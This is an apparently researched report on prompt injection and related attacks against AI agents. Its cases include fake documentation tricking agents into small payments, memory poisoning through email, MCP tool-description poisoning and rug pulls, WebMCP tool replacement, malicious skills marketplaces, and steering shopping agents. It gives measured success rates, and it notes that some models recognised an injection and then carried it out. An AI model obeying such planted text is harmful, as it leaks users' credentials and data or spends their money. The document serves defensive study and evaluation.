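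Many agents ask a person to confirm each action, but an attack can sometimes give an agent authority it lacked at the start. In several cases that Willison describes, a coding agent had permission to write files, and the attacker used this to change the agent's own settings and add more dangerous tools to the list it could use without confirmation.

A payment scam that Zscaler reported by early July 2026 shows the simpler route. The attacker published fake documentation for a Python library and filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly in searches for help with the library. In the page's structured data, and again in text positioned off the screen, the attacker claimed that resolving a particular error required a $3 developer licence. The page had options to pay by card or in cryptocurrency.

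Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix that error. The agent searches the web, opens the fake documentation and reads that the licence will fix it. If the agent has a payment tool, it may buy the licence because the request looks like part of the job, as with the sixth quiz problem. The site then generates a worthless key.

Without the payment tool, the agent could only have told the developer about the fee. A confirmation step would have let the developer refuse, but the developer might have been fooled too, because the page showed human visitors the same false demand. A spending limit might not have helped. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen amounts of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' usual spending limits (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*).

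Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse and pay, running it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money and deliberately setting no spending limit. Four models made the payment: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B. The two Llama models date from 2024, but Gemini 3 Flash was less than a year old. Zscaler doesn't report how many attempts each model had, and a model that refuses once may pay the next time. The test therefore shows that a page from the live web can make some agents pay, but not how often they would.

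The attacker's GitHub account held ten repositories that linked to similar sites. According to SC Media, the sites were meant to get agents to make small payments, for example to buy market analyses or settle copyright disputes.

### A false DeBank

The second campaign Zscaler reported aimed to make AI assistants trust a fake site rather than make an immediate payment. The site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used a similar address. It contained hidden instructions for language models to treat it as the official site and rank it first in searches for DeBank, along with made-up signs of quality, such as a user trust score of 9.9 out of 10. An assistant that accepted these claims could send its user to the fake site, where the user might hand over money or login details. The assistant would not need permission to make payments or log in, because the user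 would do so.

In this test, Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the 26 models which addresses were trustworthy. No model accepted the false DeBank site when the real one was among the pages supplied. GPT-5.4 accepted the false site when it was supplied alongside other web pages but without the official address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the false site when it was the only page supplied.

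The company's total of two models out of 26 therefore combines failures under different conditions. The test was also easier than ordinary use because the models were told in the question to judge whether a site was genuine. A user who asks how to log in to DeBank usually gives no such instruction.

### The July disclosures

Constantin (2026) argued in *AI agent security*, an article for The Next Web, that four pieces of research published over about ten days in July 2026 exposed the same flaw. They have less in common than that suggests, because only one relied on planted text. It used email to put false entries into an assistant's memory.

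The first concerned Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Manifold Security found that another extension on the same computer could forge a user's click and start one of nine tasks built into Claude, including tasks that read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. The attacker could choose the task but not write new instructions. The attack worked because the agent had the authority to perform these tasks and there was no check on who had clicked. Manifold classes it as indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because Anthropic wrote the prompts.

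By default, the user still had to approve the forged task, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without the user's approval, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6. Manifold demonstrated the forged trigger, but no one has reported an attacker using it against real users.

Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic in May. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it, saying an earlier report already covered the underlying problem. The Hacker News inspected the version released on 7 July and found the flaw still there. No patch had appeared by 14 July.

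Another of the four, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, tracked changes to connectors rather than describing an attack. Connectors link an assistant to services such as Slack or Dropbox. From mid-May to the end of June, 931 of 2,517 connectors changed. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools to create, edit or delete content, and some of the new actions could send messages out.

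This matters for the trifecta because a user may approve a safe combination of tools that later becomes unsafe. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. Most such changes are probably ordinary product development, and the study found no attack for a vendor to fix. PromptArmor sells monitoring for these changes, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The remaining work concerned tampered open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The attacker alters the model itself, so the agent doesn't have to read a hostile page.

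Other demonstrations that summer began with web pages. The security company LayerX got the agents in AI browsers to treat their task as a game in which their usual rules did not apply. Mascellino (2026) reported in June, in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, that the affected products included ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* (2026) lists six affected products and describes agents copying users' credentials and sending them to the attacker. It says OpenAI fixed Atlas, a patch from Anthropic reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and three smaller vendors did not reply.

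AI browsers are an obvious target for such attacks because the same program opens strangers' pages, uses its owner's logged-in accounts, and can submit data to other sites. In August, researchers from Zenity Labs showed at the Black Hat security conference that they could hijack agents in five browsers without the user clicking anything. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists data theft and account takeover among the results. These tests show that the attacks work on real products, but not how often attackers use them.

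### Poisoned memory

Many assistants store notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or facts about their work. Memory poisoning is an attack that puts a false or biased entry into those notes. The assistant reads planted text and saves something from it. Later, during another task, the harness retrieves the entry and adds it to the context, where the model may treat it as existing knowledge.

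The conditions for harm therefore don't have to hold at the same time. An assistant might read a hostile page and save a note from it while it has no authority to pay, then use that note a month later in a session where it does. By then the page is no longer in the context, and a user who checks the current task will find nothing suspicious.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario that Forcepoint uses to model the threat. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains hidden text naming a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that company.

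An entry saved in an agent's memory can also cause a leak. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), an agent answers questions about an outside source and saves a rule hidden in that source. When the user later asks for a calendar event, the rule makes the agent add the attacker as an attendee, which discloses the event's details. The entry can also be worded as a fact instead of an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a document stating that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain address to stay on the office WiFi. An agent may save that as company policy, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

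The most detailed test used email instead of web pages. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents an inbox of ordinary messages and one hostile message meant to plant a false memory. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a new session. They compared simple, handwritten attacks with emails from MemGhost, a language model they trained to write hostile emails. The training used a local imitation of an agent, so it required no access to the victim's agent.

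The table shows the results for three of the six models, on 56 cases each. The agent checked the inbox on a schedule in background runs and at the user's request in the others.

| Model | Best handwritten attack, background | MemGhost, background | MemGhost, user asks | MemGhost, user also asks for a report of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
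| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

The first two columns show why some studies find strong models almost immune while others find them easy to fool. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 resisted every handwritten attack, but more carefully written messages still fooled them. The instructions that researchers have found on the open web are mostly cruder, so their low success rates are weak evidence of how a capable attacker would do.

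Asking the agent what it had done made the attacks succeed far less often, mainly because the answer exposed them. GPT-5.4 still saved the false entry in 67.9% of those cases, so the user would have had to notice it in the answer and delete it. The attacks were also less effective in the cybersecurity category, where agents often saved the bad advice but sometimes declined to apply it later.

Other tests also found that agents don't always act on the planted entries they save. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five agent designs with four models, also planting the entries through email. In one example, a message falsely reports that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. On average, the agents stored about 98% of the planted entries, but only about 60% later affected what an agent did.

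The evidence for web pages is weaker. Torres and colleagues criticise an earlier study of web-searching agents because its attack worked only after the agent had stored the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent. Another well-known attack, MINJA, stored its entries in over 95% of attempts and succeeded in over 70%, but its attacker writes to the agent directly as a user. TechRadar also notes that a later paper described MINJA's test conditions as idealised.

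*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which a document or web page makes an assistant store a false fact about its user. So a single reading can be enough to plant an entry, at least in a demonstration. There is less evidence that the entry will still bias advice weeks later. Zhang and colleagues tested a later session but did not model how memories fade or merge over weeks of use, and they used only test accounts. Their test also began with the email already in the inbox, so it did not account for spam filters.

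Microsoft has reported companies targeting real users with "Summarize with AI" buttons that try to plant favourable entries in their assistants' memories. These attempts are not evidence that any user acted on a planted entry and lost something as a result.

### Losses by real victims

Some accounts of the Zscaler campaigns report attempts as losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, says the campaigns caused financial losses. The security company Rescana also refers to confirmed payments traced to them.

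Zscaler's own evidence doesn't support this. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page specified, and Zscaler suggests the attacker may have used the wallet for earlier scams. Even a payment of exactly the right amount could have come from a person, because the page showed human visitors a payment request for the same sum.

Two other incidents in 2026 did affect people outside a test. Both began with text on a platform where anyone can post.

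In February, an attacker compromised a release of Cline, a popular AI coding tool. Cline used an AI agent to sort the problem reports people filed on its GitHub page. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could trigger this agent by filing a report, and the agent had permission to run commands and edit files. The security researcher Adnan Khan published the weakness on 9 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to an instruction in the title of one report. The attacker obtained the credential for publishing Cline and, on 17 February, released a version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without the user's consent.

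That version stayed available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports approximately 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one computer can download a package more than once. The harm was unwanted software with full access to people's systems, and no specific financial loss is known. If the sorting agent had only been able to label reports, the planted title could have caused little more than a wrong label.

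The clearest financial loss came in May, from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, had created the wallet automatically. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account controlled it entirely. The attacker first sent the wallet a non-fungible token, a unique digital item, which allowed it to make transfers. A Morse code message on X then led Grok to authorise a transfer.

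OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records a transfer of 3 billion DRB tokens and classes the harm as having occurred. The case is not a pure example of a planted instruction, because the attacker was addressing a chatbot that answers the public. But the attack also depended on the chatbot having authority, and the attacker supplied the missing authority as a gift.

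Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's founder said 80% had been returned, leaving roughly $30,000 to $40,000 in dispute. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that the recovery depended on people coordinating after the transfer, because no limit had stopped it.

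## Altered tool descriptions

An agent learns what its tools do from text in the model's context. For each tool, this text includes a name, a tool description (which explains what the tool does and when to use it) and a list of parameters, the details that a call has to supply. The tool's supplier usually writes all of it, so an attacker who supplies a tool, or takes over someone else's, can put text in the model's context without planting anything in a web page.

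### How a model picks a tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting tools to models. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, for example to read a calendar or send email. When a user connects a server, the agent's software requests the server's list of tools and copies their names, descriptions and parameters into the model's context. The model compares the user's request with the descriptions and chooses a tool, which the server then runs.

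The model normally doesn't see the code behind a tool, so it can't check whether the description is true. MCP also doesn't limit a description's length or content.

A tool's supplier can abuse its description by adding an instruction that works against the user (tool poisoning), wording the description so that the model chooses the tool over its rivals, or changing it after the user has approved the tool. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a set of safety tests for agents that use MCP, lists these as separate attacks, but one supplier could combine them.

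### Instructions in a description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" and demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a popular coding agent. The researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and gave it a text parameter that addition doesn't need. The tool's description contained an instruction to read files that hold credentials and pass their contents in that parameter. The agent followed this instruction when the user asked for a sum. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could approve the sum without seeing the stolen credentials.

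In a second experiment, the adding tool caused harm even though the task didn't use it. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server with the adding tool. This time, the adding tool's description contained a false rule that the email tool had to send all messages to a different address. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead.

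This works because the model reads the descriptions of all connected tools in the same context before it chooses any tool, so a sentence in one description can affect how it uses another tool. Restricting what the untrusted tool may do does not help, since the trusted tool carries out the attack. The user's activity log would list only the trusted tool, and the wrong address would appear only in the details of the call.

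Invariant Labs sells protection for agents, and its demonstrations show only that the attack can work. Later studies measured how often it does.

### How often models comply

For *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers and used language models to help write poisoned tools to add to them. They report 1,348 test cases, although their breakdown by type adds up to 1,497. In each case, the model received a server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request, such as to create a file. They counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote a call to a genuine tool that did what the attacker wanted. Calls to the poisoned tool itself counted as failures, so every success is of the kind that Invariant Labs showed with email.

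The test covered 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted, was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the average at 34.3%. Reasoning made the attacks more successful, raising the rate for Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. Models rarely refused outright, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

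The most successful attacks, with a 46.7% success rate, changed one detail of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. These attacks may be harder for a model to detect because the rest of the call matches the request.

Wang and colleagues also tested tool descriptions containing attack texts copied from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of instructions planted in tool results. At most 0.1% succeeded on the one model they tried. Their explanation is that a tool result is the newest text in the context when the model decides what to do next, whereas a description is one of many and needs some link to the user's request. If they are right, most of the crude instructions found on web pages would work poorly in tool descriptions.

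All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable, but this is no longer generally true. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios in July 2026. They ran each combination of model and scenario through 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and through OpenAI's interface without a framework. The agent had five working tools for handling files and web requests, a folder containing an invented secret, and a connection to a malicious server. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the rate depended heavily on the model.

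| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, so newer models don't always do better. The figure for Claude Fable 5 excludes 68 runs in which the provider's content filter stopped the model before it produced any output. The test included no Gemini models.

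Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, whereas models in MCPTox almost never refused. But in 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection and then carried it out, as a few models did with instructions on web pages.

The study counted anything from reading the secret file to sending the secret out as a "success". The secret reached the researchers' server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of those that produced a verdict. In another 487 runs, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. Most of the remaining successes were calls to tools on the malicious server, which only recorded the calls. A real attacker would have received whatever the model put into those calls, so the true leak rate is probably between 2.8% and 22.9%.

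The attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1 depended heavily on the test. It was 70.9% in MCPTox, which only required the model to write a tool call, and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, which required the agent to make the call. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so R1 may look safe partly because it handles tools badly.

The low rates for the best models were also measured using known attacks. The 45 scenarios are based on published techniques, which may have appeared in the models' training data, and none was adapted to a particular model. The MemGhost tests showed that a model that resists handwritten attacks may still be vulnerable to better-adapted ones.

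The frameworks did little to stop the attacks. None of them inspected tool descriptions, and in nine of the 12 set-ups attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. Pydantic AI and AG2 had lower rates because of features that weren't designed to defend against poisoning. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects a tool with the same name as an existing one, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because its way of running tools rarely completed the outgoing request.

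### Descriptions worded to win

A supplier can also reword a tool's description just to get the tool used more, without attacking anyone. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far wording alone can shift a model's choice of tool. For test questions that each came with one suitable tool, they added an identical copy of the tool and edited the copy's description. The model could call either tool or both.

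Every pair of tools was presented in both orders because position has a large effect of its own. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly.

The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool for every time it correctly used the original.

| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
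|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool, plus a request to call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim to be the most effective tool | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Request to call it whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claim that someone actively maintains it | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Claim that OpenAI trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Example of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several of these together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

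For both models, praise alone worked better than an instruction alone. The result for combined edits did not hold as strongly across all ten models in the study. The combination beat the original description by only about 3 to 1, while the single sentence with both praise and a request beat it by about 11 to 1. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was especially sensitive to that sentence but showed little preference for the combination. Most of the models were small and all are now old, so the study provides little evidence of how strongly current models respond to this kind of wording.

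The edits didn't make the models' calls noticeably less accurate, and since the tools were identical, only the rival supplier would have lost out. Users lose when the favoured tool is worse, more expensive or malicious. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) cites work in which priority signals in a tool's description steered models towards an attacker's tool even though trusted alternatives were available.

Some of these changes to tool descriptions are not manipulation. Anthropic recommends usage examples because they help models, and it is useful to know that someone maintains a tool, if that is true. Users would probably object to false claims of quality, but a supplier's sincere praise of its own tool is harder to judge. The same difficulty arises when agents choose between products.

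### Changes after approval

Some agents ask the user to approve a tool before its first use. The user approves the tool as it is described at the time, but the server that supplies it can send a different description the next time the agent connects. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull. Willison gives the example of a tool that looks safe when the user approves it but a week later is sending the user's access keys to an attacker.

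According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since it was approved. A client could store a fingerprint of the approved description and compare it each time it connects, but none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined did so.

PromptArmor's count of changed connectors suggests that honest suppliers revise their tools often. If users were warned about every change, many of the warnings would be about harmless ones, and users may then approve a harmful change without reading it.

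Researchers and software makers also disagree about who should do the checking. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that protection against rug pulls comes from reviewing tool calls in the application that runs the agent. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that an attacker must already control the server, and that its documentation describes servers as trusted.

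Microsoft's argument has some merit, since installing a stranger's software has always been risky. But a user can choose a server carefully and still be attacked if someone compromises it later. A poisoned description can also lead the agent to misuse tools that the malicious server could not reach directly. Reviewing calls is a reasonable safeguard only if the review shows the relevant details, which it did not do in Invariant Labs' test of Cursor.

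### When the website writes the tools

With MCP, a user or developer normally decides to connect a server. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent. A shop could provide one tool for searching its stock and another for paying, so the agent doesn't have to find and click the right buttons. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft, whose editors work at Microsoft and Google, compares such a page to an MCP server that runs in the browser. Websites can test the feature in a public Chrome trial.

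The tool descriptions come from the site, so an agent may have a stranger's tools in its context as soon as it opens a page. Planted page text and poisoned tools then become largely the same problem, because the same people can write both. Poisoned tool descriptions may be harder to defend against, because an agent can treat a product review as data and ignore any instructions in it, but it can't use a tool without letting the description guide what it does.

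The people designing WebMCP recognised this early. The minutes of a December meeting list three routes for prompt injection: tool descriptions, the results that tools return, and the input that agents give to tools (W3C, 2025). Even a tool on an honest site can return an attack, for example in comments from other users.

A tool's parameter list can leak personal data without any hidden instruction. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a presentation by a Microsoft employee, describes a shop whose dress-search tool asks for the customer's age, location and pregnancy status, as well as size and price. An agent that knows these facts from the user's profile may fill them in to be helpful, and the shop then learns them without asking the user.

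Huang's other example is a tool named "finalizeCart". An agent trying to show the user the cart might call it and complete the purchase by mistake. Huang notes that this isn't really a security concern, since it could happen without anyone intending it, but a dishonest shop could choose an ambiguous name on purpose. The proposal's security document warns that a tool isn't guaranteed to do what it declares. Jones (2025), commenting on that warning in a W3C discussion, feared having to pay for things an agent had ordered by mistake, and wanted a separate check that results match intentions.

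The specification was slower to address these risks. Di Maio noted that the security section of the 27 February 2026 draft contained only a link to the separate document. That section has since been written. One idea in the separate document is to cap the length of descriptions, which is expected to leave less room for attacks but not prevent them.

Test results suggest that a cap on description length would do little to stop attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner that flagged descriptions over 500 characters, the maximum that Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends to websites. The length check flagged two of the 45 attack scenarios, and the scanner's check for instruction-like wording had already caught both.

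Chrome's advice also asks sites to label tools that change nothing, tools that take serious actions such as payments, and tools whose results may contain text from outsiders. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly states otherwise. These labels help an agent on an honest site, but an attacker who runs a site also writes its labels, and a false "read-only" label could lead the agent to skip a confirmation. Chrome also advises agent developers to limit which sites an agent can contact during a task.

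In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly different threat, in which a legitimate site loads a malicious script from another company, such as an advertising network. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, checking out a shopping cart and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker.

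| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a genuine tool during the session | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Claim the genuine tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Add a tool whose description makes it a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Put the same kind of instruction in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |

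Replacing a tool almost always worked, since the agent chose the right name and had no sign that the code behind it had changed. A better model can't do much about this, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were just as easy to fool. Newer models did somewhat better against the added tool, which fooled them 59% of the time on average, compared with 74% for the older pair. Replacement usually broke the user's task, which might raise suspicion, but the researchers note that an attacker could avoid this by returning a normal-looking result.

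The agents never called a tool with a neutral name and description, so they weren't trying every tool on offer. In one test, a tool with a read-only label and an official-sounding name succeeded 87% of the time, but in another, a tool with the same label and different wording succeeded only 6% of the time. The name may have mattered more than the label.

These experiments used a software imitation of WebMCP instead of Chrome's own version, so a real browser might block some of the attacks. A malicious script on a checkout page can steal what the customer types there even without an agent. WebMCP also gives the script a way to get information that the agent brings with it, such as the user's profile or something it read on another site. When the researchers restricted what data outside tools could receive, the agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but no data reached the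 attacker.

### Skills marketplaces

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with program code, that tell an agent how to do a new task. It has more influence than a tool description because the agent is supposed to follow it step by step. Unit 42 notes that skills for OpenClaw, the agent the attacker installed in the Cline incident, can use the agent's permissions. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to.

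In early February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 apparently came from one campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools and software updaters. Their documentation included instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and files.

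Most of this was ordinary malware disguised in a new way. The false installation step could fool a person as easily as an agent, and the campaign doesn't show how often agents obeyed it. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on the marketplace. The campaign shows that attackers will use such a marketplace on a large scale when publishing is easy.

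Estimates of the number of malicious skills differ. Koi, which sells protection against malicious skills, had found 824 among more than 10,700 by 16 February. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from about 12% to less than 8%. VPNCentral reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by 5 February. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed were malicious. The companies examined the marketplace at different times and may have counted removed or repeated packages differently.

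A later paper, *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), compares several scanners on ClawHub skills and finds that they disagree, which suggests that automated scanning won't give a definitive count. It also cites evidence of similar problems in earlier marketplaces, including a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills that found weak vetting and changes to skills after approval.

### AGENTS.md files

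Software projects often include an AGENTS.md file with instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests or format the code. Many agents load it automatically when they open the project. The developer who wrote the file wants agents to follow it, and so do most people who download the project.

When a developer opens a stranger's project, the stranger can influence what the agent does through the project's instruction file. For example, the file might include an instruction to run a setup script before every test. Such instructions are normal, and the agent can't tell from the wording whether the script is harmless. Filtering out instructions doesn't help because the whole file consists of them.

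The risk also exists in projects that a developer trusts. Anyone who gets a change to AGENTS.md accepted can influence the agents of everyone who works on the project, and reviewers may give a text file less attention than code. An agent with permission to edit files could also change AGENTS.md after reading a hostile web page. In later sessions, it would then read the planted instruction as part of the project's own rules, much as it would read a poisoned memory.

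## Steering an agent's choices without giving orders

Steering by content means influencing an agent's choices through what it reads, without telling it to do anything. An agent comparing restaurants or phone covers bases its conclusion on the pages it reads, so whoever publishes those pages can shift the conclusion through their claims, wording, layout or quantity. Filtering out instructions doesn't prevent this, because the pages don't contain any.

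Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, show that one short sentence can be enough to steer an agent's recommendation. Deep-research agents run many searches on a question and then write a report with sources. On topics such as local restaurants or cancelling a subscription, they keep finding the same few pages on Reddit and similar sites, where anyone can post. The researchers had one agent look for the best Mexican food near Austin, Texas. They edited the search engine's extract from a Reddit page, adding a twelve-word sentence that recommended an invented restaurant. The agent's report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited Reddit.

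Researchers ran 176 questions through three open-source agents using GPT-4o-mini. Each time, they added about 13 words recommending an invented product or service to the text the search tool returned, without changing the real web page. With Co-STORM, the most easily influenced agent, the altered extract turned up in 60.6% of runs. Co-STORM's report mentioned the invented name in 30.7% of all runs, or half of those in which the agent had seen it. Agents that saw the recommendation repeated an invented roadside assistance service at least two-thirds of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current agents may well be harder to influence.

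A filter for planted instructions looks for text that tells the model what to do. The restaurant sentence is advice to diners, and a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove the genuine advice the user wanted the agent to find. The only thing wrong with the sentence is that the restaurant doesn't exist, which can't be detected from the wording. Catching it would require an outside check, such as looking up the restaurant's address. Even that would fail against a seller who steers the agent with true statements.

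Ordinary search results give people some protection because they show competing links and who published each one. *GEO-Flag* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for detecting pages tuned to AI search, describes how a generated answer merges those sources into one text and shows less about where each claim came from.

### A true but flattering description

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an imitation online shop to find out what sways an agent's choice. Each trial displayed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or phone covers, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request to pick a good product for a typical person. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

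To measure the effect of wording, the researchers ran 200 trials with the original listings. They then showed a second model one product's details and its rivals' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal more to the buying agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. When they repeated the trials with the new text, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But three-quarters of the combinations of product and model showed no significant change, while one phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

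It is hard to say whether such a rewrite is manipulation. It meets two of the conditions for adversarial content, since the seller aims it at an AI agent and it changes what the agent does. Whether the user would object depends on why it changed the agent's choice. If the new text adds that the cover works with wireless chargers, the user gains useful information. If it only rewords the same facts in a way that happens to make the model more likely to pick the cover, the user gets a different cover for no good reason and might object even though every word is true.

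The experiment measured purchases, not the reasons for them, so it can't show whether the texts gave the buying models useful information or matched a particular model's preferences. Most of the large gains for a given type of product appeared with only one of the three buying models, which is weak evidence for preferences. It is weak because the model that wrote the texts was given different sales figures for each buyer and may have written different texts for them.

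The agents had preferences unrelated to the products. The researchers added badges and changed ratings at random, so these changes carried no information about quality. The table shows how the changes would affect how often an agent picks a product that it otherwise picks 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
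| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a screenshot.

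These preferences can also change without notice. After an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the row it chose most often moved from the bottom to the top. A shop or seller that tunes a page to one model may therefore gain nothing with another, or lose the advantage when the model is next updated.

### Lists that praise their own author

In 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the page was enough to get ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to recognise his supposed talent, and the trick takes about 20 minutes.

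Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes the test as exposing a serious flaw in common AI tools. The test does show that an assistant may accept one self-interested page when it finds nothing else. But Gizmodo points out that almost nobody searches for this topic, which makes it easy to dominate. The same page would have been less likely to succeed on a subject such as mortgages, where it would compete with thousands of others. The test was a single informal trial, so it gives no success rate.

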